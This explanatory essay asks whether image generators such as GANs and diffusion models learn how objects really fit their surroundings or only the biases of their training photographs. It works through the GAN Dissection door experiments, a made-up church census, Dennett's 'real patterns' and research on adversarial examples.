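# Do image generators learn how objects fit their surroundings, or only the habits of their training images?

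## How an image generator picks up what goes with what

An image generator is a neural network trained on many images to produce new ones that resemble them. The objects in its pictures usually suit their surroundings. *GAN Dissection* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2018) gives an example from a generator trained on photographs of churches. The researchers found a group of internal signals that make doors appear, then forced those signals on at different places in the generated pictures. According to the project page, this adds a heavy door to a large stone wall, a small door to a hut, and usually nothing to the sky.

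Nobody gave the network a rule about doors and walls. It may have learned something about buildings, or only something about the photographs people take of them. In either case, its output shows an object-context regularity, meaning that the presence or look of an object depends on what surrounds it. Such a regularity can arise without instruction because of how these networks train.

### Training against an opponent, and training on noise

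Almost every image generator has the same training target. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2025) treats the training images as a sample from an unknown probability distribution over images. Training adjusts the network until its own distribution comes close to that one. The network can therefore draw only on the training distribution, meaning how often things, and combinations of things, appear in the training images. The two main kinds of generator differ in how training measures the remaining difference between the two distributions.

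*Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, 2014) introduced the generative adversarial network (GAN), which trains two networks against each other. The generator turns a list of random numbers into an image. The discriminator takes either a training photograph or a generated image and outputs the probability that it is a photograph. The paper compares the pair to counterfeiters and police. Training alternates between improving the discriminator's ability to tell the two kinds of image apart and changing the generator so that its images score higher. The generator's step uses no photographs, so anything it learns about churches, for example, comes through the discriminator's scores.

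Goodfellow and colleagues also worked out where the contest ends. Write p_data(x) for the probability of an image x among the photographs and p_g(x) for its probability among the generated images. Against a fixed generator, the best possible discriminator outputs

D(x) = p_data(x) / (p_data(x) + p_g(x)).

If the generator makes pictures of a door hanging in the sky and the photographs contain none, D is 0 for those pictures, and training pushes the generator away from them. If it makes heavy doors in stone walls half as often as the photographs show them, D is 2/3, and the generator can raise its score by making more. This pressure disappears only when D is 1/2 everywhere, which happens exactly when the generated images and the photographs have the same distribution. The proof of this assumes networks of unlimited capacity. Real networks stop short of the optimum, and Goodfellow and colleagues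 warn in particular that the generator may map too many different random inputs to the same image.

Diffusion models do without the opponent. *Generative Models* (2026), a textbook, calls them the dominant approach today and puts GANs among the classic ones. The version that made them competitive comes from Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, who take a photograph and bury it in random noise over 1,000 small steps. The state after any number of steps t has a simple form:

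x_t = √ᾱ_t · x_0 + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε

Here x_0 is the photograph, ε is pure noise, and ᾱ_t falls from almost 1 to almost 0. With the paper's settings, the photograph's weight after the last step is about 0.6 per cent. Each training example mixes a randomly chosen photograph with random noise, in proportions set by a randomly chosen step. The network receives the mixture and has to predict ε. Its error is the squared difference between its prediction and the true noise. The prediction also gives an estimate of the score, the direction in which a noisy image must change to become more probable. To make a new picture, the generator starts from pure noise and runs the steps backwards, removing a little of the predicted noise each time.

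Removing light noise need not teach a model much about doors, since a speckled pixel mostly resembles its neighbours. Under heavy noise, though, the area where a door belongs can be unreadable while the rough outline of a gable still shows. Squared error favours the average of all the answers compatible with what is still visible, so the best prediction for that area depends on what the photographs usually have in that place, under that sort of gable. Ho and colleagues used a simplified error measure that gives less weight to the lightly noised cases, so that training concentrates on the harder ones, and their samples improved. On LSUN, a public collection of photographs sorted by scene type, their image quality was similar to that of Progressive GAN, the GAN design behind the door experiment.

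### Layers, units, and how far information travels

A neural network is a chain of layers, each of which computes new numbers from the previous layer's output. In an image generator, most of these numbers are arranged in grids that correspond to positions in the picture. Each grid is called a feature map, and the channel of the layer that produces it is called a unit. A unit's feature map records how active the unit is at each position.

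In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) study Progressive GAN, which turns 512 random numbers into a 256 × 256 pixel image through 15 layers. The earliest layers each have 512 units on a grid of 4 × 4 cells, and layer4 has 512 units on a grid of 8 × 8 cells. Each cell in layer4 therefore corresponds to a patch of roughly 32 × 32 pixels, about the right scale for a door. In a version trained on living rooms, Bau and colleagues found almost no units in the first layer that matched recognisable objects. Many units in layers 4 to 7 matched objects or their parts, and from layer 10 onward the units matched materials, edges and colours.

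Most layers in these networks are convolutions, which compute each cell from a small neighbourhood of cells in the layer below and apply the same weights at every position. So, leaving aside effects at the edge of the grid, an identical signal can lead to different doors only if the activity around it differs. Even a neighbourhood of a few cells can be large relative to the picture. On a grid of 8 × 8 cells, three cells side by side span more than a third of the image's width.

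Attention removes the restriction to a neighbourhood by letting every position draw on every other, with weights that the network computes from the positions' contents. Ho and colleagues added attention at the 16 × 16 level of a U-Net, a convolutional network that shrinks its input to a coarse grid and then enlarges it again. *Quality-Aware Modulation for Diffusion Transformers* (2026) describes how two newer systems, Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX, replaced the U-Net with a transformer, a network built around attention layers. Many current models also run the diffusion on a compressed version of the image and then decode the result into pixels. The architecture of such a model allows a door on the left to depend on a tower on the right.

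### Why nobody has to state the rule

The architecture makes it possible for a door to depend on its wall. What makes it happen is that the network models whole images. A distribution over whole images assigns a probability to every combination of contents, which is called a joint probability, and joint probabilities fix the conditional ones:

P(door | wall) = P(door, wall) / P(wall)

The left side is the probability of a certain door given a certain wall. Suppose that 400 of 1,000 church photographs show a rough stone wall, and that 300 of those walls have a heavy timber door and 4 have a light panelled one. Then P(wall) is 0.4 and P(heavy door, wall) is 0.3, so the probability of a heavy door given the stone wall is 0.75. For the light door it is 0.01, although light doors may still be common in the collection as a whole, for example on plaster buildings. A generator that reproduces the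 joint frequencies must also reproduce this ratio. It will put heavy doors in three out of four stone walls, and someone looking at its pictures will say that it follows a rule.

Autoregressive models, a third family of generators, compute these conditionals directly. Lai and colleagues explain that these models write the probability of an image as a product, in which each factor is the probability of one piece given all the pieces before it. Halcyon, which Chandrasegaran, Zhao and colleagues present in *Text-to-Image Generative Modeling Without Language Pretraining* (2026), divides an image into 1,024 pieces on a 32 × 32 grid and generates them row by row from the top. When it generates the threshold of a door, its input already includes the sky, the roof and most of the wall.

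GANs and diffusion models represent conditional probabilities only implicitly, but fixing part of an image and having a diffusion model generate the rest gives an approximate sample from P(missing part | visible part). Song, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues used such a model to fill in missing regions and colour grey pictures in *Score-Based Generative Modeling through Stochastic Differential Equations* (2020). *Learning Energy-Based Models by Diffusion Recovery Likelihood* (2020) shows a related model completing church photographs with an area masked out.

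How strictly a model keeps to the pairings in its training images depends on the training objective as well as on the data. Autoregressive models maximise the probability they give to the training images, and diffusion models maximise a bound on it, at least in their original formulation. Lai and colleagues point out that under this objective the penalty is infinite if a model gives zero probability to something in the data. The penalty for the opposite mistake is small. A model that puts 5 per cent of its probability on pictures that never occur, and is otherwise perfect, loses only about 0.05 (that is, −ln 0.95) in average log-probability. Training therefore pushes the model strongly towards common pairings, but it can still produce an absurd one occasionally. One would expect such a model to learn that the sky is usually empty, rather than always empty.

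The formula also doesn't show why two things appear together. It works equally well in reverse, to give P(wall | door), and the same joint frequency could arise because builders hang heavy doors in stone walls or because photographers happen to like churches that have both.

### What "never told" means

Early scene generators received almost no human guidance about what their training images showed. Bau and colleagues write in their 2020 paper that "no human annotations are provided to a GAN", yet their GAN developed units that match trees and doors. To find the tree units after training, the researchers used a separate network, trained on labelled scenes, that marks which pixels show which kind of object. This network had no part in training the generator. People did choose the photographs, however, and training the generator only on pictures they had identified as churches gave it some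 information about what belongs together.

Text-to-image models, by contrast, train on images paired with captions, and a caption can describe how an object usually fits its surroundings. One caption in the dataset behind Halcyon describes bright, even lighting making a kart and its rider stand out against darker surroundings. A network called a text encoder turns the caption into lists of numbers, called embeddings, and passes them to the part of the model that makes the image. In Qwen-Image, for example, pieces of text and image then interact in a single attention stream, as *Text Template Tokens Are Implicit Semantic Registers in Diffusion Transformers* (2026) describes.

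The encoder may also add knowledge from its own training. Spingarn, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Text-to-Image Models Need Less from Text Encoders Than You Think*, describe a progression from CLIP, an encoder trained to match images with their captions, to the language model T5 and then to large language models such as Qwen. *SeFi-Image* (2026) uses a language model as its encoder, chosen partly for its grasp of spatial reasoning and of relationships between several objects. By Chandrasegaran and colleagues' count, systems that use language pretraining have typically trained on between 10¹² and 10¹⁴ tokens (words or fragments of words) of plain text. That much text very likely contains some information about which doors belong on which buildings.

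It is less clear whether the image model uses any of this. Spingarn and colleagues replaced the embedding of each word in a prompt with an average of that word's embeddings at the same position in unrelated sentences. This removes the encoder's information about the prompt as a whole and keeps only word meanings and word order. Three current models produced images about as good, and about as faithful to the prompt, as with the full embeddings. So the relating of words to each other seems to happen mostly in the image model itself. But an averaged embedding of "cathedral" can still carry the language model's general associations with cathedrals, such as heavy doors, so the experiment does not rule out that the image model uses them.

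Chandrasegaran and colleagues tested the contribution of language more directly by leaving it out. Halcyon trained only on about 100 million captioned images. At 0.52 billion parameters, it scored 48.0 on a measure of the distance between generated and real images, where lower is better. Using the first tenth of the training budget for plain text raised the score to 51.6, and using half raised it to 65.1. Even when the text was added to the full image training, the score was 49.2. Starting from a language model already trained on 36 trillion tokens gave 47.8, compared with 46.6 for the same network with random starting values. These results make it hard to argue that image generators need language models to produce coherent scenes. However, the measure is global, and a model could gain or lose a particular piece of knowledge about doors without changing the score noticeably.

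Some systems add words to the user's request before the image model starts. *Lens* (2026) uses a 20-billion-parameter language model as its text encoder and a separate module, the Reasoner, to rewrite vague requests into detailed prompts. If a user asks such a system for a hut, the rewritten prompt may already specify a low doorway with a curtain across it. The doorway in the picture would then fit the hut because of text the user never saw.

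## What would make a learned regularity true of the world

A dependence is world structure if it holds among the things depicted, regardless of who photographs them or how people choose the images. It is a dataset artefact if it holds in the training images only because of how people took, selected or processed them. A dependence can also have both sources. For example, heavy doors can appear with stone walls in photographs partly because builders combine them and partly because photographers favour scenes with both.

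A line of algebra separates the two contributions. Write "kept" for the event that a church ends up among the training images. Then

P(door | wall, kept) = P(door | wall) × P(kept | door, wall) / P(kept | wall)

The first factor on the right is a fact about buildings, while the fraction after it depends on photographers, websites and whoever assembled the collection. If a church's chance of being kept depends only on its wall, the fraction equals 1. The photographs then show each kind of door on each kind of wall at its true rate, even if stone churches are heavily over-represented. The rate is distorted only if, among churches with the same wall, the door affects which ones are kept.

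### Four explanations of a matching door

Suppose a generator puts a heavy plank door in a rough stone wall. It may have copied all or a recognisable part of a training photograph (memorisation), in which case the door suits the wall because it did in the original. Or the network may only be making nearby pixels agree in colour and texture (local consistency), so that a rough grey-brown wall gets a rough grey-brown door. A patch mosaic, a new image assembled from training patches that agree with their neighbours, would have the same effect.

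The explanation could also be how people chose the photographs, if their choices made the pairing common. Or it could be building practice, if the generator has learned a rule under which doors vary with walls roughly as they do on real churches.

These explanations can overlap, because copying and local consistency describe how the generator makes the door, while collection and building practice explain why the pairing is in the photographs. For example, a generator may copy a photograph of a typical church, or it may learn a flexible general rule that reflects only photographers' taste.

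### A census of churches

The figures in this example are invented. In the training photographs, 95 per cent of stone churches and 20 per cent of plaster churches have plank doors. In a census of all the churches in the region, the rates are 60 per cent for stone and 20 per cent for plaster. A generator trained on the photographs reproduces the rates in the photographs.

This generator matches its training data. Its pictures also show the correct direction of the dependence, because plank doors are more common in stone walls. But they overstate its strength, since the gap between stone and plaster is 75 percentage points in the pictures and 40 in the census. The odds of a plank door on a stone church are 19 to 1 in the photographs and 1.5 to 1 in the census. By the algebra above, a stone church with a plank door was therefore almost 13 times as likely to be kept in the collection as a stone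 church with another kind of door.

It matters whether that preference was for plank doors in general or only for plank doors in stone walls. If the same factor of 13 had applied to plaster churches, about 76 per cent of the plaster churches in the photographs would have plank doors. The gap between stone and plaster would then be 19 percentage points, which is too small, but the ratio of the odds of a plank door in stone to the odds in plaster would still be 6, as in the census. In the original example that ratio is 76. Anyone who claims that a generator has the strength right therefore needs to specify the measure.

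If the census had instead found plank doors on 20 per cent of churches of both kinds, an extreme enough preference for plank doors in stone walls could still have produced the same photographs. The generator would then have exactly the same weights, but the dependence it had learned would be purely an artefact of that preference. So inspecting the generator and its training images cannot settle whether the regularity is true of churches without some information from outside the collection.

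### Tests that tell the explanations apart

An independent collection of images can help show whether a pairing reflects the world or the way the training images were collected. A heritage survey that photographs every church in a district would work, but a second archive of holiday pictures might share the bias of the first. If plank doors go with stone walls in the survey too, collection cannot fully explain the pairing. If they don't, building practice cannot explain it, at least in that district. Neither result is evidence about copying or local consistency, which concern how the generator works.

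To test for copying, researchers need a combination that the training images lack. They could remove every round stone tower from the training images, train the generator, and then get it to produce one. If the tower has a suitably heavy door, the picture is not a copy of a whole photograph. The door alone might still be a copy, which researchers could check by searching the training images. This test would not rule out local consistency. It would also not rule out the effect of how the images were collected, since a generator can extend photographers' taste to a building that none of them photographed.

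To rule out local consistency, one can change the relevant cause and hold everything else fixed. For instance, one could turn a chapel into a cathedral while leaving the patch of wall around the door unchanged. If the door grows, agreement with its immediate surroundings cannot be the reason. Changing something that should be irrelevant, such as the season or the height of the camera, is just as informative. If the door changes type when snow is added, that suggests the generator has learned a habit of the photographs. Passing both tests does not rule out collection as the explanation, because photographers' preferences may also depend on the building.

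The last test is whether the regularity is as strong in the generated images as it is in the world. If 60 per cent of stone churches have plank doors, a sample of 400 generated churches has a standard error of about 2.4 percentage points, so chance would not explain a result of 95 per cent. A result close to 60 per cent would rule out the kind of collection bias in the example. It would not rule out copying, because a generator could also get every rate right by replaying a fair sample of photographs or by assembling doors and walls from fairly sampled patches.

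### When is a pattern real?

The tests presuppose a difference between patterns that are really there and patterns that are not. In *Real Patterns* (1991), the philosopher Daniel Dennett offered a criterion for telling them apart. He was mainly interested in whether beliefs are real, but he began with pictures made of 900 black or white dots. Sending one dot by dot takes 900 bits. If the dots form black and white bars with a few stray dots, sending the rule for the bars and a list of exceptions takes fewer bits. For Dennett, a pattern exists in some data if some description of the data is more efficient than the dot-by-dot list, whether or not anyone ever finds that description.

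The church example easily passes the compression test. For 1,000 stone and 1,000 plaster churches at the census rates, an ideal code based only on the overall share of plank doors takes about 1,940 bits to record every door. A code that also uses the wall takes about 1,690. In the photographs, adding the wall cuts the total from 1,970 bits to about 1,010. So the dependence of door on wall is a real pattern in both, and a much stronger one in the photographs. However, the photographs would compress just as well if the photographers had created the dependence entirely, so compression can establish that the archive contains a pattern but not what caused it.

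The second part of Dennett's account is more helpful. He treats each picture as a window on a larger world of data, and counts a pattern as real if people can profitably bet on it. Suppose a ticket costs 90 cents and pays a dollar if the next stone church has a plank door. The buyer gains 5 cents on average if the church comes from the archive, but loses 30 cents on average if it comes from the census. Whether the pattern is a good bet therefore depends on where the next church comes from, and for a claim about buildings it has to come from the census.

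He also allows that two people can bet successfully on different patterns in the same data, one simple but noisy, the other more complicated but more exact. "Stone churches have plank doors" and a longer rule that mentions date and county could both describe real patterns in this sense.

In *Is Any Pattern Nonreal?*, the philosopher James McAllister (2026) thinks this tolerance has no limit. He points out that any dataset can be written as any chosen pattern plus a remainder, and he denies that successful prediction picks out the real patterns. If a pattern fits new data worse than old, then on his view we have learned only that its noise level is higher than we thought, and any cut-off for acceptable noise would be arbitrary. Compression doesn't pick out the real patterns either, because how well a pattern compresses the data depends on what else is in the data. Rearranging the other causes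 can make a spurious pattern compress the data better than a genuine one, even though the genuine pattern's cause operates as before.

James Ladyman and Don Ross had already tried to tighten the criterion by adding, roughly, that a pattern is not real if a more economical one makes the same predictions. McAllister replies that this allows only one real pattern per dataset, and that the only reason for the limit is convenience. Sea-surface heights contain several patterns at once, from the bulge due to the Earth's rotation to the local effects of tides and wind. He concludes that all patterns are real, since something in the world must have caused every component of the data.

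His chapter appeared in a volume of new work on Dennett's idea. One of its editors, Tyler Millhouse, defended the general programme in an interview with the University of Arizona College of Information Science, *Real Patterns in Science and Nature* (2026). Millhouse holds that information theory can explain in what sense imperfect or idealised models still give us information about reality. This describes the programme's aim but does not answer McAllister's argument about noise.

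McAllister's argument does less damage in the case of generated doors than it seems to. He may be right that the 95 per cent in the photographs has real causes, but some of those causes are builders and some are photographers, and the question is still how much each contributed. The main finding is then the rise in noise from 5 per cent in the archive to 40 per cent in the census, which he would treat as a mere correction. This finding doesn't need an arbitrary cut-off, because the rate on real churches provides a definite quantity for comparison.

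### Predictive patterns that people do not see

Networks also pick up patterns that people cannot see, as research on adversarial examples has shown. These are images altered too slightly for people to notice, but enough to make a classifier (a network that assigns labels to images) give the wrong label. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) that many such errors come from patterns that are genuinely predictive.

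"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" defines a feature as any function f that turns an image x into a number. With two classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label, meaning that the average of y·f(x) is above zero. It is robust if the average of y·f(x + δ) is also above zero when an adversary chooses the small change δ to each image that makes this value as low as possible. A useful feature that fails this second condition is non-robust.

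Their central experiment used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. The researchers altered each training photograph imperceptibly until a classifier assigned it to another class, then relabelled it as that class, so a picture of a dog might be labelled "cat". To a person, the resulting training set looks mislabelled. Yet a new classifier trained on it got 63.3 per cent of ordinary, correctly labelled test photographs right, compared with 10 per cent for guessing and 95.3 per cent for normal training. In a harsher version, the researchers gave all photographs of the same class the same wrong label, so the visible content consistently pointed to the wrong answer. A classifier trained on this set still got 43.7 per cent right.

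The new classifier must have learned something from the invisible alterations that also holds in ordinary photographs. But the test photographs came from the same collection as the training ones. The experiment therefore shows that these features generalise to new images and are not accidents of a small sample, but not whether they would hold in images that somebody else collected. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) allows for both possibilities, describing some non-robust features as small patterns entangled with visible ones and others as predictive artefacts of the dataset.

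Critics had dismissed non-robust features as noise, while defenders had called them part of the inherent geometry of the data. In *Understanding Adversarial Examples Requires a Theory of Artefacts for Deep Learning* (2020), the philosopher Cameron Buckner added a third option. These features could be processing artefacts, which are systematic, reproducible patterns that come from the interaction between an instrument and the world. For example, the pitch of a train's horn seems to drop as the train passes, although the horn itself does not change. The shift misleads people who don't know its cause, but those who understand it can use it to measure the train's speed.

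Image generators produce artefacts of this kind. Early GANs made pictures with faint checkerboard patterns. Researchers traced these patterns to the way the networks enlarge their grids, and later learned to reduce them. The patterns arise inside the network, unlike dataset artefacts, which are already in the photographs. Local consistency, such as a door taking on the colour of its wall, is closer to Buckner's idea to the extent that it results from how the network computes neighbouring pixels.

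Another of his examples fits the census case well. When engineers approximate a sudden jump in a signal by adding up smooth waves, the sum overshoots at the jump, and adding more waves moves the overshoot closer to the jump without removing it. The overshoot accurately marks where the jump is but not how high it is. Similarly, the generator reproduces which walls tend to have plank doors but not how strong that tendency is.

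Buckner connects this with a puzzle from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Something is "grue" if it is green before some future date or blue after it. Every emerald examined so far fits "emeralds are grue" as well as it fits "emeralds are green", so the evidence alone cannot explain why we extend one claim to unexamined emeralds and not the other. W. V. Quine answered that evolution has tuned human perception to categories that tend to be useful. A network has no such history. In the church example, "stone churches have plank doors" and "photographed stone churches have plank doors" fit the training images equally well, and differ only in whether they cover churches nobody photographed.

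Buckner himself raises the main difficulty for his proposal. If an artefact is an unwanted product of processing, then what counts as one depends on what somebody wants. The overshoot helps a doctor who is timing heartbeats but could mislead one who is setting a pacemaker's voltage. Similarly, an architectural historian would treat the surplus of plank doors as an error, while a student of photographic taste would treat it as a result. This seems tolerable as long as the claim being tested is explicit, because the origin of the surplus is a matter of fact however anyone uses it.

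Buckner's practical advice includes triangulation, which means applying several methods to the same data and putting more trust in features that all of them find. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) did something very similar in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, though they didn't present it as a test of Buckner's idea, and their result is the most serious challenge to Ilyas and colleagues. They built training sets that contained only robust or only non-robust features, and trained networks on them in four ways, including as diffusion models. They then measured how accurate a simple classifier was when it used what each network had learned, as a fraction of the accuracy achieved after training on the original images. In the worst of the four cases on CIFAR-10, robust features kept 0.791 of the original accuracy and non-robust ones kept 0.307. For diffusion models trained on Tiny-ImageNet,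 a more varied collection, the figures were 0.861 and 0.141.

Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one way of training. They count a feature as truly useful only if it works under every method. This definition is strict, because a real feature may be detectable only by some observers. Birds with four types of colour receptor, for example, see real differences in plumage that most people miss. The result gives some reason to expect that a diffusion model's doors depend on patterns people can see. It cannot show that those patterns are true of buildings, because all four methods trained on the same collections, and a surplus of plank doors in a collection is both visible and robust. Comparing methods can reveal this kind of bias only if the photographs vary as well as the networks.

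Another objection, which Buckner attributes to Eric Wallace, is that the relabelling experiment was a case of distillation, in which the first classifier passes on what it learned from correct labels through the alterations it guides. Ilyas and colleagues accepted this, but replied that only non-robust features could have been passed on this way. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) identifies a separate class of "adversarial bugs", alterations that exploit a blind spot in one particular network and use no predictive feature of the data. Ilyas and colleagues had allowed for such cases, so this limits their explanation but does not overturn it.

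### Shadows, thresholds and Gothic doors

What makes a regularity true of the world also depends on why it holds. Some constraints are physical. On level ground, an upright post of height h casts a shadow of length h / tan(a) when the sun is at angle a above the horizon. A two-metre post has a two-metre shadow at 45 degrees and one of about 3.5 metres at 30. We don't need to count real cases to find the right strength for this regularity, because it follows from geometry, which applies equally to objects that no one has ever photographed.

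Other constraints are functional. Doors usually meet the ground or a step because people have to walk through them. A door halfway up a wall is physically possible, and some exist. Warehouses have loading doors on upper floors, and many medieval Irish round towers have entrances several metres up. Dennett describes regularities that persist under selection pressure because they are good design, without anyone having to write the rule down, as with the aerodynamics of birds' wings. The placement of thresholds seems to be one of these regularities, since people would soon complain to a builder who got it wrong. A generator that had learned the function of doors, and not just their usual position, should place a door higher when there is a hoist above it.

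Conventions are a harder case. Gothic walls tend to have doors with pointed arches, but a round-headed door would stand up and let people in just as well. The regularity exists because masons learned from one another, patrons wanted what they had seen elsewhere, and later restorers added doors in what they took to be the medieval style. The "world" that the generator is supposed to match is here the result of human choices. Unlike the photographers' choices, which produced pictures, these choices produced the buildings that a claim about Gothic doors describes.

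Even then, the census needs a date and a place. The churches standing today are the ones nobody demolished, and their doors are often much younger than their walls, so "60 per cent of stone churches" could be right for the present and wrong for 1400. Unseen combinations cause a different problem. A shadow on an imaginary building has a correct length, but no builder has ever settled what a door in a Gothic space station should look like. A generator can extend the convention sensibly or oddly, but no fact about space stations would make its door correct.

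## Switching door units on inside a generator

In their 2018 door experiment, Bau and colleagues asked whether a generator contains internal variables for objects such as doors or only patterns of pixels, and whether such variables cause the objects or merely accompany them. Their method keeps the signal for a door constant while the surroundings change, so it can show that the surroundings shape the door, but not that the resulting match is true of real churches.

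### Finding the units that draw doors

The search begins with a measure of overlap. A unit's feature map is coarse, so the researchers enlarge it to the size of the picture and mark the pixels where the unit's activity exceeds a threshold. The segmenter, the separate network trained on labelled scenes, marks the pixels that belong to a class of object, such as tables. The intersection over union (IoU) compares the two regions across many generated pictures:

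IoU = (pixels in both regions) / (pixels in at least one of them)

If the region where a unit is on and the region occupied by a class each cover 1,000 pixels and share 500, their intersection over union (IoU) is 500/1,500, or about 0.33. One unit in a dining-room generator reached 0.34 for tables, although the tables differed in colour, material, shape and clutter. For each class, a unit counts as on above the threshold that makes its on/off state most informative about whether a pixel belongs to the class, relative to the total uncertainty in both.

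Overlap shows only that a unit is active where tables appear. To test for a cause, Bau and colleagues forced units to zero (ablation) or to a fixed high value (insertion). For doors, this high value is the unit's average activity at places where the generator draws a door. They then compared how much door the segmenter found in the two cases:

average causal effect = (share of door pixels after insertion − share after ablation) / (share in unaltered pictures)

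If doors normally cover 1 per cent of the pixels, but cover 3 per cent after insertion and 0.2 per cent after ablation, the effect is (3 − 0.2) / 1 = 2.8. Dividing by the normal share makes the effects comparable between rare and common objects.

Most objects depend on several units. Layer4 of a living-room generator has 65 units that match sofas. There are more than 10³⁵ ways to choose 20 units out of 512, too many to try, so the researchers instead give every unit a coefficient between 0 and 1. At 0.3, ablation lowers the unit's activity by 30 per cent, and insertion moves it 30 per cent of the way towards its fixed high value. The coefficients start in proportion to each unit's IoU with doors. An optimiser then adjusts all 512 together to make the causal effect large, with a penalty that keeps coefficients low unless they contribute. The researchers keep the 20 units with the highest coefficients.

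### The same signal in different places

The door experiment uses a Progressive GAN trained on the church photographs in LSUN. The generator first makes an ordinary picture from a list of random numbers. The researchers then run it again from the same numbers, but at layer4 they pick one cell of the grid and set its 20 door units to their fixed values. Nothing else at layer4 changes, including the other 492 units in that cell. The remaining layers then finish the picture.

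Bau and colleagues show the result on five buildings. The doors differ in orientation, size, material and style, and each suits its building. In one case the signal enlarged a door that was already there. They also averaged the effect over many positions, grouped by what the segmenter had found there beforehand. The signal produced doors on buildings, particularly where there had been a window or bricks, but could not produce one in the sky or on a tree.

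Many church windows are well above head height, where few builders would put an entrance, so it is doubtful that a church window is a plausible place for a door, as Bau and colleagues suggest. A simpler explanation for why the generator can put a door there is that a window is already an upright, framed and often arched opening, so turning it into a door takes few changes. Comparing windows at ground level with higher ones could separate the two explanations. If both turn into doors equally easily, the generator is responding to how an opening looks rather than to what a door is used for.

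The absence of doors in the sky is also weak evidence about what the generator has learned, because neither real skies nor photographs of them contain doors. A generator would leave doors out of the sky whether it had learned how objects fit their surroundings or only the habits of its training images. The match between door and wall could be more informative, because photographers' preferences might make it different in photographs than in real buildings. However, the study only gives examples of this match and doesn't measure it.

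### Following the signal through the later layers

Even the measurement of placement depends on the segmenter, which learned its labels from scenes where doors are in walls. It might therefore miss a door-shaped patch in the sky, or wrongly label a dark patch on a wall as a door. Such networks can mislabel strange pictures. When Bau and colleagues analysed an older GAN that made distorted bedrooms, the segmenter labelled parts of them as sky, ground and buildings. They dealt with this by leaving out units associated with unrealistic images. Their 2020 follow-up gives the segmenter's average IoU for objects as 23.4 per cent, so its pixel counts are rough.

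The 2018 study includes a check that largely avoids this problem. The researchers inserted the door signal at a sample of positions in layer4 and measured how much it changed the activity in each later layer. They divided each channel's change by its usual magnitude so that naturally active channels would not dominate. The same small change at layer4 grew through the network and peaked at layer12. By layer14, the effect was larger near buildings than near trees and sky. The researchers also compared insertions that visibly changed the picture with those that did not.

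This makes it unlikely that the generator was drawing doors in the sky that the segmenter missed. Replacing smooth sky with a door should take a larger change than replacing a window with one, yet the change in the sky was smaller. The check is less helpful for comparing places within a building, because it measures only the size of a change. Windows may really produce more doors than other parts of a wall, or the segmenter may just recognise doors more easily at windows.

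The tracing also does not explain why the signal fades. Bau and colleagues end the paper by asking why a door cannot go in the sky and how the later layers suppress it. Two obvious candidates are the other 492 units in the cell, which keep their original activations, and the neighbouring cells, which still contain sky.

Their procedure for choosing units hints that neighbouring cells affect whether a door appears. To train the dials for insertion, they used only positions where a door appears if all 512 units in the cell take their door values, because, they explain, doors will not appear in most of the sky, grass and trees. If overwriting a whole cell of sky does fail, the neighbours must be responsible, since nothing of the sky is left in that cell. A direct test would overwrite one cell of sky, then a block of nine, and record when a door appears.

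### Removing windows

Switching units off also gives evidence about which objects go with which surroundings. In a generator trained on conference rooms, switching off 20 units chosen for people, curtains or windows removed most of those objects. Switching off 20 units chosen for tables or chairs made them smaller and sparser but rarely eliminated them. In bedrooms, windows were as hard to remove as tables and chairs were in conference rooms. In some scenes, a similar-looking object, such as a painting, replaced the window.

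Bau and colleagues suggest that an object is hard to remove when the generator has learned that the scene must contain it. A conference room, for example, needs chairs. They add that modern building codes require bedrooms to have windows, a pattern the GAN "seems to have caught on to".

The building codes may well be part of the explanation, but a photographer standing with their back to the window can leave it out of a picture of a legal bedroom. How often windows appear in the training images therefore depends on where photographers stand as well as on what builders do. Photographers may like to include the window because it makes a room look bright. Separating the two influences would require a survey of real rooms.

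The difference may also have a technical explanation that involves no rule about bedrooms. If the bedroom generator spreads its windows over 60 units and the conference-room generator uses 25, removing 20 units will leave far more window in the bedroom. The figures of 60 and 25 are invented, but the problem is real because the researchers removed 20 units in every case. Removing successively more units from both generators would help test this explanation. If windows remain in bedrooms after every unit that matches windows is off, the rest of the scene must be producing them.

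### A unit for letterbox bars

One unit in layer4 of a living-room generator is active on white bars along the top and bottom of the picture. These bars, called letterboxing, fill the empty space when someone fits a wide image into a taller frame. They are not part of the living room, so this unit represents a dataset artefact. It is in the same layer as the 65 sofa units, in the same kind of generator. Finding a unit for something is therefore no evidence that the thing exists outside the photographs.

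The segmenter had no label for the bars, and Bau and colleagues report the unit as an example of what their automatic method misses. To assess what it misses, they asked people to describe what each of the 512 units in that layer highlights. People agreed on a word for 201 units, and the segmenter gave no confident label to 47 of those. A search that starts from a list of doors, trees and sofas is more likely to overlook habits of the photographs than facts about rooms, so the inventory of units looks more like a list of real things than it is.

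Other units caused visible defects that were not in the photographs. The researchers picked out 20 of them by eye, in about ten minutes, and switched them off. On pictures where these units were highly active, the distance between generated and real images fell from 43.16 to 27.14, while switching off 20 random units left it at 43.17. People judged the repaired picture more realistic in 72.4 per cent of comparisons. The distance score measures only likeness to the real images, so if those had letterbox bars, removing the bars from a generated picture would worsen its score, even though the picture would look more like a living room.

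### Did the follow-up measure style?

The 2020 study repeated the door experiment on a larger scale and with some changes to the method. Bau and colleagues chose the 20 door units by IoU alone, without optimising for their effect, and set each one to the level it exceeds only 1 per cent of the time. They tried the insertion at every position of the 8 × 8 grid in 10,000 generated pictures, 640,000 insertions in all, and counted the new door pixels. Doors again appeared easily on buildings, especially over existing windows, but almost never in trees or sky. Where doors appear therefore does not depend on one particular way of choosing the units or setting their strength.

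The count covers only how much door appeared and where. For size, shape and style, the study shows four insertions in two pictures. Three produced doors that suit their surroundings, and the fourth, on a tree, produced nothing. So the interesting finding, that the same signal produces a different and suitable door on each building, rests on a few examples that the researchers selected.

To measure how well the doors match their buildings, researchers could insert a door on several hundred buildings and record the height, colour and angle of each door and of the wall around it, which would not be difficult. They could then pair each door with a wall from a different picture and see how much worse the fit becomes. If the original pairs fit no better than the shuffled ones, the doors only seemed to match because of which examples were chosen. Even a clear difference could arise just because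 the generator keeps nearby parts of an image consistent.

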